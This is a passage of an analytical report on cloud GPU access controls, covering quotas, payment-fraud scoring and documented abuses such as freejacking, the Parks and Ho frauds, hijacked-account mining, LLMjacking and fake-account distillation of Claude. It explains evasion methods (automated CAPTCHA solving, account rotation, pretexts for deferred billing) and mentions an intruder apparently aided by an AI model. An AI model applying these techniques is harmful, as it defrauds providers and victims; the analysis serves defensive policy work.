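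Prepayment is better for honest newcomers than a quota of zero. The Google customer with the Korean speech model could have started on Runpod with $10.

### Contracts instead of quotas

A customer who wants a thousand GPUs for a year will usually negotiate a contract. At a neocloud, the order form then largely replaces a quota, because it fixes how many machines the customer gets and on what terms. At Nebius, reserved GPUs do not count towards quotas. CoreWeave sets quotas for each type of machine in each zone, and only customers it has approved can request increases, which they do through a support ticket.

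A large GPU order gives the provider a strong reason to investigate the customer's finances. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 1,000 GPUs cost $1.8 million a month, or about $22 million a year. Under its terms, CoreWeave bills on-demand use at the end of each month, charges invoices below $20,000 to a card, and gives customers 15 days to pay larger ones by bank transfer. A customer with 1,000 on-demand GPUs could therefore owe more than $2 million before its first payment was late.

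Long contracts carry a different risk, since the provider may have bought hardware for a customer who then stops paying. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta requires Meta to pay the remaining fees for the whole term if CoreWeave ends the agreement because Meta broke it. CoreWeave can give the reserved machines to another customer and subtract what it earns from them from the amount Meta owes.

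CoreWeave doesn't publish what it examines before approving a customer, but a lender in its position would want to know which legal entity is signing and whether that entity has the money. Checking both should reveal far more than a card check does. CoreWeave also talks to some customers after they start, and trial customers must agree to periodic check-ins about their usage.

A credit review can miss a restricted customer because it mainly checks whether the customer will pay. A well-funded front company with audited accounts might do better than an honest start-up, as it might in a hyperscaler's quota review.

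### How resale hides the user

Suppose a company rents 1,000 GPUs under such a contract and lets another firm use 200 of them. The chip owner has one account and one invoice covering both firms, and the second firm's training run may look just like the first company's from outside. If the second firm rents some of its share to a third, there are two companies between the chip owner and the user.

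CoreWeave's standard terms forbid customers from renting or leasing the service to others, and its agreement with Meta forbids this without CoreWeave's written approval. Meta also promises that it has identified itself accurately and has given no false information about its end users. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans customers from hiding their identity and makes them responsible for what their own users do.

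These clauses give CoreWeave a strong legal position once it has discovered a breach, but they are less help in discovering one. Under the policy, CoreWeave may investigate suspected misuse but has "no obligation" to do so. The Meta agreement also bars CoreWeave from looking at the data Meta processes unless CoreWeave needs to do so to provide the service or the law requires it. It is reasonable for Meta to keep a supplier from reading its training data, but the restriction also makes an unauthorised user harder to spot.

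CoreWeave also allows approved resellers, and its standard terms treat the reseller as the customer. The reseller therefore makes the sanctions declaration about itself and promises not to pass the service on in breach of sanctions. This leaves much of the job of checking the final user to a company that earns money from each sale.

This shows that a provider can check its direct customer carefully and still not know who the final user is. It isn't evidence that hidden resale is common at CoreWeave, because contract clauses don't show how often customers break them.

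Marketplaces have a small version of the same problem. Vast.ai lets users transfer credit to any other user whose email address they know, so one person can pay with a card in their own name while another rents the GPUs. A parent might do this for a student, but a dishonest renter might also use it to keep their name off the payment. Vast.ai collects the money, so the machine's owner need not deal with either person.

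### Where refused customers go

Strict checks at one company would barely reduce the total amount of illicit compute if refused customers simply moved to the least demanding provider. There is little evidence that they do. The customer in *AWS limit increase denied* planned to switch and hoped that not too much of the work depended on AWS. This is only one honest customer's plan, and dependence on a provider can make moving difficult.

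GMI Cloud, a GPU provider, advertises to teams that "do not want their launch blocked by a quota review". It presumably thinks there are enough of these teams to be worth advertising to, although the advertisement doesn't show how many switch. On the same page, it recommends that customers whose data and services are tied to one hyperscaler stay there, "quota friction and all". Since this advice comes from a competitor, some refused customers probably do wait.

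Neither source includes numbers. A test would compare applications across providers before and after one of them tightened its rules. Fireworks AI's switch to prepayment could have provided such a test if the company and its competitors had published their sign-up figures.

It's also hard to say which provider is the least demanding, because they refuse customers for different reasons. Lambda would turn away a student in Romania with a debit card, but Runpod might well accept them. A sole trader in Switzerland without a tax number could not use Thunder Compute, but Switzerland is on Lambda's list. Refused customers need only one provider whose checks they can pass, and for a small job they can probably find one easily.

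Vo Van Nam is an exception, because Azure credits can't be spent at Runpod and moving there would mean paying cash. The postdoc with a Google Cloud grant has the same problem. Free credits keep low-risk customers like these from moving.

A fraudster with no working card gains little by moving to a prepaid provider, because customers there can't run up an unpaid bill. Someone with a stolen card might gain more, especially if the new provider's card checks are weaker. Strict checks at one company may well push this kind of fraud towards others, but prepayment still limits the loss at each prepaid provider to what can be charged to the card.

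Restricted customers are the most likely to move successfully because they can pay, but their options depend on how many GPUs they need. A few dozen are easy to find, but a thousand GPUs working on one model are much harder to find because they need very fast connections between machines. Lambda said in 2025 that its ordinary on-demand machines could exchange at most 10 gigabits a second, which is very slow for a large training run. Connections between marketplace machines may be even slower because the machines may belong to different owners in different places.

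A restricted customer who wants a large cluster will probably have to negotiate with a salesperson or rent from someone who already has one. For small jobs, a hyperscaler's refusal probably does little to stop a determined customer from getting GPU time. A refusal of a large contract is harder to get around, but the decision is mostly up to people whose main concern is whether the customer can pay.

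## Payment fraud checks and two schemes that tested them

A provider that bills after use has to decide within seconds whether a stranger with a payment card is likely to pay. It usually relies on software that combines many weak clues into one estimate of risk. Cloud companies publish very little about their own systems, but the general method is well known.

### How a provider scores a sign-up

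The provider asks the card's bank whether the number, expiry date and security code are valid, and often whether the billing address matches. It may also place a small hold on the card, typically about a dollar, and cancel it later. A successful hold shows that the card works, but the person using it may not be its owner, because a stolen card works until somebody notices the theft. The hold also doesn't show that the card can cover a $5,500 bill. A prepaid card with $5 on it would pass, which helps explain why Lambda and DigitalOcean reject prepaid cards. Some banks also ask the cardholder to confirm the payment on a phone, which is much harder for a thief to get past.

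Phones and devices provide more clues. Entering a code from a text message takes an honest customer a minute, but someone opening a thousand accounts may need a thousand phone numbers. The browser reveals the type of device, its language and its time zone, and the internet address gives a rough location. A mismatch, such as a card from Ohio used in a browser set to Singapore time, can suggest fraud, but the customer could also be an American on a business trip.

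Links between accounts are probably the most useful clue for catching people who return after a provider closes their accounts for fraud. If a new account shares a card, phone number or device with a closed one, it is probably fraudulent too. But legitimate accounts can also be linked, since students in one dormitory share an internet address and a consultancy may pay for twenty clients with one card.

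The software then turns the clues into a score. A simple version starts with the share of sign-ups that are fraudulent and adjusts it for each clue. In an invented example, 2% of sign-ups are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 49. If fraudsters use VPNs three times as often as honest customers, a VPN raises the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. If they also use prepaid cards four times as often, a customer with both has odds of 12 to 49, or about 20%. A device from a closed account might be 50 times as common among fraudsters, which would raise the probability to about 92%.

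Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the clues are independent, and they often aren't. People who care about privacy may well use both a VPN and a prepaid card. More sophisticated systems therefore learn from past accounts how much weight to give each combination.

The provider can accept the customer, refuse them, or set a challenge, such as asking for a second card, an identity document or a prepayment. Challenges suit customers with middling scores, since most honest customers can pass them. But some honest customers will give up and go elsewhere, and a patient fraudster may pass.

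### The cost of being too strict

The right cut-off depends on what the provider stands to lose. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from accepting a fraudster and *V* the profit from accepting an honest customer. Accepting makes sense if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently, if *p* is below *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose an honest customer is worth $500 to the provider. If a fraudster could run an eight-GPU machine for a weekend and leave a $5,500 bill unpaid, the provider should refuse anyone with a fraud probability above about 8%. If the fraudster could take only $50 of time on one small GPU, the cut-off rises to about 91%. The customer with a VPN and a prepaid card, whose fraud probability is 20%, should therefore be refused the eight-GPU machine but allowed the small GPU.

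The same invented values give the costs of three policies for 10,000 sign-ups, of which 200 are fraudulent. The costs include $500 of lost profit for each honest customer refused.

| Policy | Fraudsters accepted | Honest customers refused | Cost if each fraudster takes $5,500 | Cost if each fraudster takes $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 49 | $464,500 | $28,500 |
| Moderate | 30 | 294 | $312,000 | $148,500 |
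| Strict | 10 | 1,470 | $790,000 | $735,500 |

The cheapest policy is the moderate one when $5,500 is at stake and the lenient one when the stake is only $50. A provider that gives new accounts a low starting quota can therefore screen sign-ups less strictly.

Even under the moderate policy, 294 of the 464 people refused (63%) are honest, because honest customers far outnumber dishonest ones overall.

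A real provider would struggle to fill in this table. It learns about the fraudsters it accepted, often weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a charge. But it rarely learns that it refused an honest customer, because that person never gets the chance to pay a bill. To estimate how many honest customers it refuses, it would have to accept some high-scoring customers at random and absorb the losses.

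### PurpleUrchin and the free accounts

Free accounts often require no card, so the provider must rely on its other checks. An operation called PurpleUrchin got past these many thousands of times. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how its operators mined obscure cryptocurrencies on free accounts, a practice known as freejacking. They mostly used services where programmers test and run software, including GitHub, Heroku and Buddy. The mining ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs. A free GitHub account offered 2,000 minutes a month, on what Morin took to be two processor cores.

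Morin's team at Sysdig, a cloud security company, found more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 Buddy accounts. About ten weeks later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the group behind the operation Automated Libra. At its peak in November 2022, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

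Both companies sell protection against such abuse, so they have a reason to make it sound alarming. But Unit 42 based its count on more than 250 gigabytes of data it collected from the operation, which is better evidence than a vendor's survey. The 130,000 figure is the total number of accounts created over time, not the number running at once.

The operators automated the whole sign-up process. Their software varied its apparent location, received the confirmation emails and solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from bots. One GitHub CAPTCHA asked users to pick out a spiral galaxy, and the operators solved it with basic image analysis.

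Links between the accounts should have been easier to spot. Most of the GitHub usernames Morin lists are combinations of "web", "linux" and "app", followed by a string of eights. Several of the group's projects disappeared while Sysdig was watching, so GitHub may have noticed some of the accounts, but Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub or the operators had removed the projects. The group later used randomly generated names.

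Card checks also failed at services that billed for extra use. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards. One of the largest balances it found was only $190. It suspected that others were much larger but gave no total.

Morin estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. At those rates, the accounts Sysdig found would have cost about $21,000 to $29,000 a month. If all 130,000 accounts Unit 42 counted had used up one month's allowance, the cost would have been roughly $0.9 million to $2 million. These figures are based on the prices of paid plans, so the providers' actual spending on electricity and hardware was probably much lower.

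Morin estimated that the operators would have needed about $103,000 of GitHub's resources to earn $137. At $15 an account, that is nearly 6,900 accounts for a month, earning two cents each. The returns were so poor that Morin wondered whether the operation was a decoy or a trial run for something more profitable.

If an account earns two cents, even a small cost to open it makes the scheme unprofitable. A phone check would probably be enough if each number cost the operators ten cents. A $7 monthly fee would certainly be enough, unless they paid it with stolen cards.

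Heroku decided to end its free plans before either report came out. It announced the change on 25 August, two months before Sysdig's report, and began closing the plans on 28 November (Heroku, 2022). The announcement said that Heroku's teams were spending an "extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of the free plans. It didn't mention PurpleUrchin, although the group's accounts were presumably part of the problem. After the change, running a program on Heroku cost at least $7 a month.

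PurpleUrchin was one of many groups doing this. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists similar abuse at GitLab, Microsoft Azure, CircleCI and others. LayerCI, one of the companies affected, complained in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that rising coin prices had made the abuse worthwhile. The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. Some providers responded by requiring a card even for free accounts.

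Ending a free plan stops freejacking on it, but honest users lose the plan too. Heroku promised a separate programme for students and nonprofits, which would leave it far fewer users to check. Closing its free plans may also have pushed some miners to other services. The mining group's GitHub sign-ups peaked in the month the plans closed, a month after Sysdig exposed the operation. This timing is consistent with a move from Heroku to GitHub, but it could be a coincidence.

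### The Parks case

Charles O. Parks III, a self-styled cryptocurrency expert from Nebraska, used far fewer accounts. Between January and August 2021, he took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*. Prosecutors did not name the providers, but DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports losses of $2.5 million at a Seattle company and more than $969,000 at a Redmond company, almost certainly Amazon and Microsoft.

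Parks opened accounts under various names, email addresses and company affiliations. He then persuaded the providers to give him better terms, including higher levels of service and permission to pay later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Parks told one provider that the computing was for an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. When the providers asked about strange usage and unpaid bills, Parks deflected their questions.

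GPUs were a large part of what Parks wanted. The indictment, as Toulas quotes it, describes repeated requests for expensive GPU machines and the launch of tens of thousands of such machines. Parks must have faced a quota review at some point, since the requests would otherwise have been unnecessary. But 10,000 students would have seemed a plausible reason to need a lot of computing.

The most expensive mistake was probably letting Parks pay later. Unpaid use averaged more than $14,000 a day over eight months. A missed payment is the clearest sign that a customer does not intend to pay, and a provider that postpones the bill sees that sign later.

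The check on links between accounts also failed, at least for a time. Parks set up five accounts at one of the companies, according to Reddick's report on the indictment, *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. Twice, the company suspended an account for nonpayment and fraud, and Parks was using a new one within a day.

Checking that Parks's companies existed might not have helped, because some of the email addresses belonged to MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, which he did operate. An identity check would have been more useful if the provider had required Parks's own documents for every account and compared them.

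The Justice Department does not explain why the mining stopped in August 2021. The most likely reason is account suspensions, which the provider had already used at least twice, but Parks could also have quit. The arrest came 32 months later, in April 2024, so it was not the cause. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025, a judge sentenced Parks to a year and a day in prison, ordered the forfeiture of $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and left repayment to the providers for a later decision.

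AWS had already lost millions to a similar fraud. In late 2017, Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, posed as Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games, and obtained $5.4 million of services from AWS and Google, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). Ho persuaded providers to raise his limits and defer billing, and was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*.

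A credit check on Merrill would have found no problem, because the real Merrill could easily have paid. His finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. AWS suspended the account in January 2018 after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" for payment without success. A Singapore court later sentenced Ho to ten years in prison for this and other offences.

In both cases, the providers made their worst mistakes after sign-up, when the men told convincing stories to get more compute. Courts punished both men, but only years after the mining had ended. The providers had detected them much sooner because the men hadn't paid their bills.

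### Why small accounts suit mining better than training

PurpleUrchin had thousands of times as many accounts as Parks but probably far less computing power. If each of the 130,000 accounts used GitHub's full allowance for one month, running on two cores that each performed 10¹¹ useful operations a second (a generous estimate), the total would be about 3 × 10²¹ operations. One machine with eight H100s could do that in 11 days at the speed assumed in earlier sections.

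Parks's $3.5 million would buy about 31,000 hours on AWS's eight-B200 machine at its 2026 list price. That is enough for 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 250 times as many. Training AlphaFold 2 would take less than 10²³. Parks's own GPUs were older and slower, so these figures show what a fraud of that size could obtain today.

Even if the small accounts had offered GPUs, they would have been awkward to use for training one large model. In mining, each machine makes its own guesses and needs to send only short messages, so the others can continue if one account disappears. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines work on different pieces of the data and must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can start the next step.

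In a hypothetical case, a fraudster has 100 accounts, each with one machine containing eight H100s, and wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The machines process 4 million tokens, or fragments of text, in each training step.

| Connection per machine | Calculation per step | Exchange of corrections per step | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
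| 3,200 gigabits a second | 0.75 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 88% |
| 10 gigabits a second | 0.75 seconds | 32 seconds | 2% |

The calculation takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections come to 20 gigabytes, and with a standard method each machine sends about twice that. The table assumes the machines do not calculate while they wait. With the slow connection, which Lambda offered on its ordinary on-demand machines, all 100 machines together would do the work of two or three.

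Providers place machines with the fast connection close together in one cluster and normally rent them to one customer. Someone with 100 unrelated accounts can't count on getting neighbouring machines, or on being able to connect them to each other.

Slow connections are less of an obstacle than they used to be. Developers have trained models of about this size over the internet by letting each group of machines work alone for many steps before combining the results. If the 100 machines combined their results once every 500 steps, the average wait would fall below a tenth of a second per step, although the model might learn a little less from each step.

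The fraudster would still need many accounts with good GPUs. At full speed, the 100 machines could reach 10²³ operations in under four days, but 10²⁵ would take about a year. If each account lasted only a weekend, that year of computing would require about 18,000 accounts, each approved for eight GPUs. With default quotas of zero, that looks close to impossible. A few large accounts like those Parks obtained are the more realistic route to a big training run.

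### Fake accounts for access to AI models

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which ended one of the main ways to make money from stolen GPU time. An operator with many small accounts can now make money by selling access to AI models instead. Each question to a model is a separate job, so the operator can spread questions across any number of accounts without connecting them.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, from August 2026, describes a service called Poison Claude that sells cheap access to Anthropic's models. According to its advertisements, the service relies on free sign-up credits, such as the $100 that AWS gives new Bedrock users. That credit wouldn't pay for even an hour on an eight-B200 machine, but it buys many short answers from a model. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that the service had nearly 900 active users, a number exposed by a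 mistake in the service's settings.

Okta sells identity checks, so its broader claims need some caution. It reports that fraudsters use bots to open fake accounts and pool their credits, and it mentions Google's credits for AI start-ups, which go up to $350,000. Its evidence on start-up credits includes a reseller's own claim to use them, but a reseller has an incentive to exaggerate its supply. Google also presumably examines an application for $350,000 more closely than AWS examines one for $100.

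Independent researchers have found similar methods in public software. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can use. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. They contained 1,588 separate routes to a model, and 304 of the routes (19.1%) could choose between accounts or rotate through them. The findings show that the tools exist, but the researchers did not estimate how common their use is.

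Hou and colleagues also repeat a figure from the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Stripe sells fraud screening, and its figure counts suspected rather than confirmed cases. The figure may not apply to people renting GPUs, since it covers sign-ups at AI companies.

The fraud in these cases targeted AI services more than it used AI. The bots that Okta describes don't need AI, and PurpleUrchin automated its sign-ups in 2022 with very simple tools. Current models should make sign-up checks and quota reviews easier to get past, though, because they can probably solve most picture puzzles and write a convincing business plan.

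Small accounts can still help someone train a large model if they collect its training data. *The alleged Claude leak* (Invezz, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, some of them through outside cloud platforms. A developer can train its own model on Claude's answers in a cluster it owns or rents honestly, so the fake accounts don't need a GPU quota or a fast connection. The accounts averaged only about 670 messages each, so many could pass as ordinary users unless somebody noticed the links between them.

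## Stolen credentials and the quotas of established customers

The checks on new customers do little to stop someone who breaks into an existing customer's account. The provider checked the customer's card, phone and device when the customer opened the account, perhaps years ago, and it doesn't usually repeat those checks when someone starts a machine. An intruder with the right password or key can use whatever GPU capacity the provider has already approved for that customer.

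### What an intruder inherits

People usually log in to a cloud account with a password, ideally backed by multi-factor authentication (MFA), which also requires something like a code from a phone. Software often uses an access key instead, a long string of characters that works until the customer cancels it. Customers sometimes leak keys by accident, for example by publishing them with their code. A key's permissions determine what an intruder can do with it. If the key only allows reading files, the intruder can't start a GPU machine without finding a way to gain wider permissions.

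Suppose the design firm from the first section has taken up AI. AWS has approved a P-family quota of 1,920 vCPUs for it in one region, but it normally runs a single machine with eight B200s, which uses 192 vCPUs. An intruder could start nine more, at a combined list price of about $1,025 an hour, or $49,000 over a weekend. Someone opening a new AWS account would usually get no GPUs.

The provider may still be right that the firm is creditworthy, because the firm probably can pay $49,000. But the provider cannot tell from the firm's good credit who is using the account today.

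### A mining campaign that used up the quotas

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, from December 2025, describes intruders who began mining in several customers' accounts on 2 November and were still active when the company published its findings. They used stolen credentials with nearly full administrative powers. AWS doesn't explain how the intruders got the credentials, but it rules out a flaw in its own services.

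The intruders looked up the victims' quotas before launching anything, to see how many machines they could run. They also tested whether the stolen credentials allowed them to start machines. Their miners were running within 10 minutes of the first access.

They then created 14 groups of machines and set each to grow automatically from 20 machines to as many as 999, which would have totaled almost 14,000. For some groups, they requested spot machines with GPUs or Amazon's AI chips, including a type with eight A100s. For others, they requested ordinary on-demand machines. This let the intruders use up the spot and on-demand quotas at the same time. When the groups could grow no further, the intruders launched more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

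The quotas therefore limited the size of the theft but did not prevent it. Victims that had never asked for GPUs may have lost only ordinary processor time, since their GPU quotas were probably still at or near zero.

AWS doesn't report how many GPUs the intruders obtained, how long the machines ran or what they cost. It also isn't clear whether the intruders mined on GPUs. The only mining script AWS describes ran on CPU cores, but it came from a part of the campaign that used no GPU machines.

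AWS noticed similar methods in several accounts and alerted the customers, who had to remove the machines themselves. The intruders had slowed the removal by turning on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, which customers had to turn off first.

### Raising the quota in the victim's name

Some intruders have tried to increase the victim's quota. In a 2023 study of mining in hijacked Azure accounts, Microsoft reported that quotas were increased up to a month before the intruders launched any machines. It considered these requests risky for the intruders, because increases go through a review and some need a support ticket.

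But the review relies heavily on the customer's record, which in these cases belonged to the victim. A request made well in advance also looks normal, since a Microsoft moderator has advised customers to ask for GPUs one to three months ahead. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these requests its reviewers refused, so the study shows that intruders could pass the review but not how often they did.

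Intruders who lacked permission to request a quota increase used the existing quota, often exhausting the available cores in several regions. They most often chose Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 GPUs. An A100 mined cryptocurrency about seven times as fast as a T4. In one case, an intruder spent three hours starting GPU machines in one region after another, across several hijacked subscriptions.

Microsoft's investigators found that the account lacked multi-factor authentication in nearly all the cases they handled. They saw no sign that anyone had guessed the passwords, so the attackers most likely used leaked credentials. The attacks ran up more than $300,000 in compute fees, although it isn't clear whether that was one victim's bill or several. The study doesn't report the number of GPUs, the total running time, or what ended the mining.

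Microsoft considered compute theft through stolen credentials harder for a provider to spot than abuse of free trials, because the intruder acts through a real customer's account. Some intruders moved a victim's whole subscription to an organisation they controlled, which hid part of their activity from the victim's administrators.

A tight quota can help expose an intruder even if it doesn't keep them out. Microsoft's warning signs include a user who suddenly has many launches fail, across several types of machine, for lack of quota. A customer with plenty of spare quota would not get that warning.

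### When a shortage stops the intruder

An intruder's launch can fail for reasons other than the quota, so a failure alone doesn't show that the quota worked. The provider may have no free machine of the requested type, or someone may have detected the intruder and cut off access. If the cause was a shortage, the intruder may succeed an hour later.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a case in which the difference matters. Brucato and Clark work at Sysdig, the security company that exposed PurpleUrchin. On 28 November 2025, an intruder found an AWS customer's credentials in storage that the customer had left open to the public. The credentials had limited permissions, but the intruder took over a program in the account that had broader permissions and used it to gain administrator rights.

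The intruder probably had help from an AI model, because they wrote working code very quickly, tried to enter accounts with obviously made-up numbers, and relied on a code repository that doesn't exist. They turned to GPUs only after an hour and 42 minutes.

| Time since the theft of the credentials | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 42 minutes | Five attempts to start a machine with eight H100s failed | AWS had no capacity available |
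| Soon afterwards | A machine with eight A100s started | The account had enough quota and a machine was free |
| Five minutes after that | The machine stopped | The intruder shut it down, for unknown reasons |
| 1 hour 51 minutes | The intruder lost access | Probably because someone had detected the intrusion |

Brucato and Clark don't mention any attempt to check or raise the quota. But the victim was already using AI in this account and had evidently received more than the usual starting quota, since the A100 machine needs 96 vCPUs. The account may well have had enough for the H100 machine's 192 vCPUs too, since AWS uses a different error message when a launch would exceed the quota.

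At $32.77 an hour, the five minutes cost less than $3. Left running, the machine would have cost about $23,600 a month.

The intruder may have wanted to train a model or to resell the machine time. A script they left in the victim's storage was meant to train a model with 12 billion parameters, but it depended on the non-existent repository and would probably have failed. Training a model of that size from scratch on one such machine would also have taken about 200 days, during which the victim would have received at least six monthly bills. This estimate assumes 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and 40% of the GPUs' rated speed.

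### AI compute without a GPU quota

The same intruder also made 13 calls to AI models through Bedrock, without starting a GPU machine. The provider runs these hosted models on its own hardware and charges customers for the text processed, so a customer's quota for GPU machines doesn't apply. Hosted models do have their own limits.

This kind of theft can cost far more than the documented GPU launches. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's article on the findings, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), reports that some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that several had never used the AI service until the intruders activated it.

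Spending $100,000 a day on eight-B200 machines at AWS's list price would take about 37 machines and a P-family quota of roughly 7,100 vCPUs. Very few companies would have that much unused quota. This compares only spending, since the price of a hosted model covers much more than GPU time and the intruders may have used far fewer GPUs.

Intruders can also easily find buyers for the access they steal. In one incident, Sugue reports, a reseller left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited access. At that price, the reseller would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost. It could make a profit with far fewer because the victim was paying for the models.

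Limits that rise automatically with use are a particular weakness here, because an intruder's spending can look like that of a growing business. Google raises customers' spending tiers this way, and the higher tiers allow between $20,000 and $100,000, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills*. Developers complained that this let intruders run up costs before anyone could step in. AWS's automatic increases in on-demand machine quotas could have the same weakness, though neither AWS nor Sysdig reports that they contributed to the 2025 intrusions.

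### Limits customers can set themselves

Multi-factor authentication would probably have prevented many of the Azure thefts in Microsoft's study. It helps less when a customer leaks an access key, because software normally uses the key without a second check, so AWS also recommends temporary credentials, which soon expire, and giving each user only the permissions they need.

Microsoft advises customers to limit unused quota and to watch for unexpected increases, especially in regions they don't normally use. If the design firm cut its quota from 1,920 vCPUs to 192, an intruder couldn't start another eight-B200 machine while the firm's own was running. A quota of zero in every other region would keep the intruder from starting one there.

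But customers have good reasons to keep quota they aren't using. A firm may need ten machines next month, and getting the quota back could take days or end in a refusal. Strict reviews of new requests may therefore encourage established customers to hold on to spare quota, which intruders can then use. Nebius cuts barely used quotas, which should also reduce what a thief can take, though only down to its fairly generous default.

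A ban on GPU machines avoids some of this problem, because the customer can lift it without asking the provider. Large AWS customers often divide their work among many accounts and set rules for all of them from one management account. Brucato and Clark recommend using such a rule to block machine types the organisation hasn't approved.

In their case, a ban on the A100 machine would probably have stopped the launch. The intruder was an administrator in one account but had failed to get into the management account, where the organisation would have set the ban. Blocking the 13 calls to AI models would have required a separate rule, which AWS also offers, to restrict which models the organisation's accounts can use.

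An AI company can't ban GPUs everywhere, but it can limit them to the accounts and regions where its engineers need them. A ban is most useful to companies that never use GPUs, although their GPU quotas may already be zero.

Spending alerts are easier to set up. Google Cloud suggests combining them with labels on the projects that need high-performance computing, so that a large bill elsewhere stands out. But an alert doesn't stop the machines, and the information can arrive late. Tech Newsday reported that some Google customers waited up to 36 hours for detailed usage data through support channels. In that time, nine extra machines would cost the design firm about $37,000.

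A hard spending cap works even if nobody reads the alert. In March 2026, Google introduced monthly caps for developers using its Gemini models (PPC Land, 2026). But a cap can also shut down the customer's own service in an unusually busy month, so a company that depends on the service might prefer to risk a large bill.

### Who pays for the stolen compute

Cloud companies describe security as a shared responsibility. The provider protects its data centres and underlying systems, and customers protect their own accounts. The AWS customer agreement, as updated in June 2026, makes customers responsible for all activity under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it.

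The design firm would therefore owe the $49,000 if one of its employees had leaked the key. The agreement generally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to charges for using the service. AWS can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably decides the use could be fraudulent, and can bill a suspicious account more than once a month.

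AWS still has some reason to look for intruders, because victims may be unable to pay or may move to another provider.

Providers sometimes waive the charges. In the forum thread *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a Google customer reports that on 24 August 2026 the company approved an adjustment of $19,522.33 for unauthorised use of its models. But on 10 September, nearly three months after the incident, the customer was still waiting for the credit.

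The outcome was worse in *Azure compromised account*, a post on Microsoft's forum. According to the post, Microsoft refused a refund and suggested signing up for fraud notifications. The account already had these turned on, but none had arrived. Support staff later acknowledged that the system doesn't detect every kind of fraud. Both posts give only the customer's side, and two cases are too few to show how often either company forgives a bill.

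Many businesses buy Azure through a reseller. If Microsoft bills the reseller directly, it holds the reseller financially liable for fraudulent activity in customers' accounts. The reseller may then have to pay Microsoft even if it can't recover the money from the customer. This gives the reseller a reason to follow Microsoft's advice to set monthly budgets and avoid giving customers full administrative access.

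Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lets customers on the two higher tiers of Google's security service claim up to $1 million in credits in any 12 months if an intruder mines cryptocurrency on their machines and Google fails to warn them. Customers must have followed Google's security advice and must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack.

The programme does not cover costs incurred after a warning, even if the customer needs another day to shut the machines down. An alert about leaked credentials counts as a warning, so a customer who overlooks one may lose cover before any mining starts. These terms give Google a financial reason to detect mining quickly and customers a reason to act on its alerts. The programme covers only mining, so it would not reimburse a customer if an intruder used the machines to train a model.

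## Detecting and shutting down abusive workloads

Google's reimbursement programme covers only mining, probably in part because the company can recognise mining much more reliably than AI training. Mining software contacts known addresses and leaves known patterns in a computer's memory. Training looks much the same whether the user is an honest customer, an intruder or a company that export rules are meant to exclude.

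### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that providers hold into five kinds, using the companies' privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
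| Readings from the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| The work itself | Code, training data | Normally not | Not applicable |

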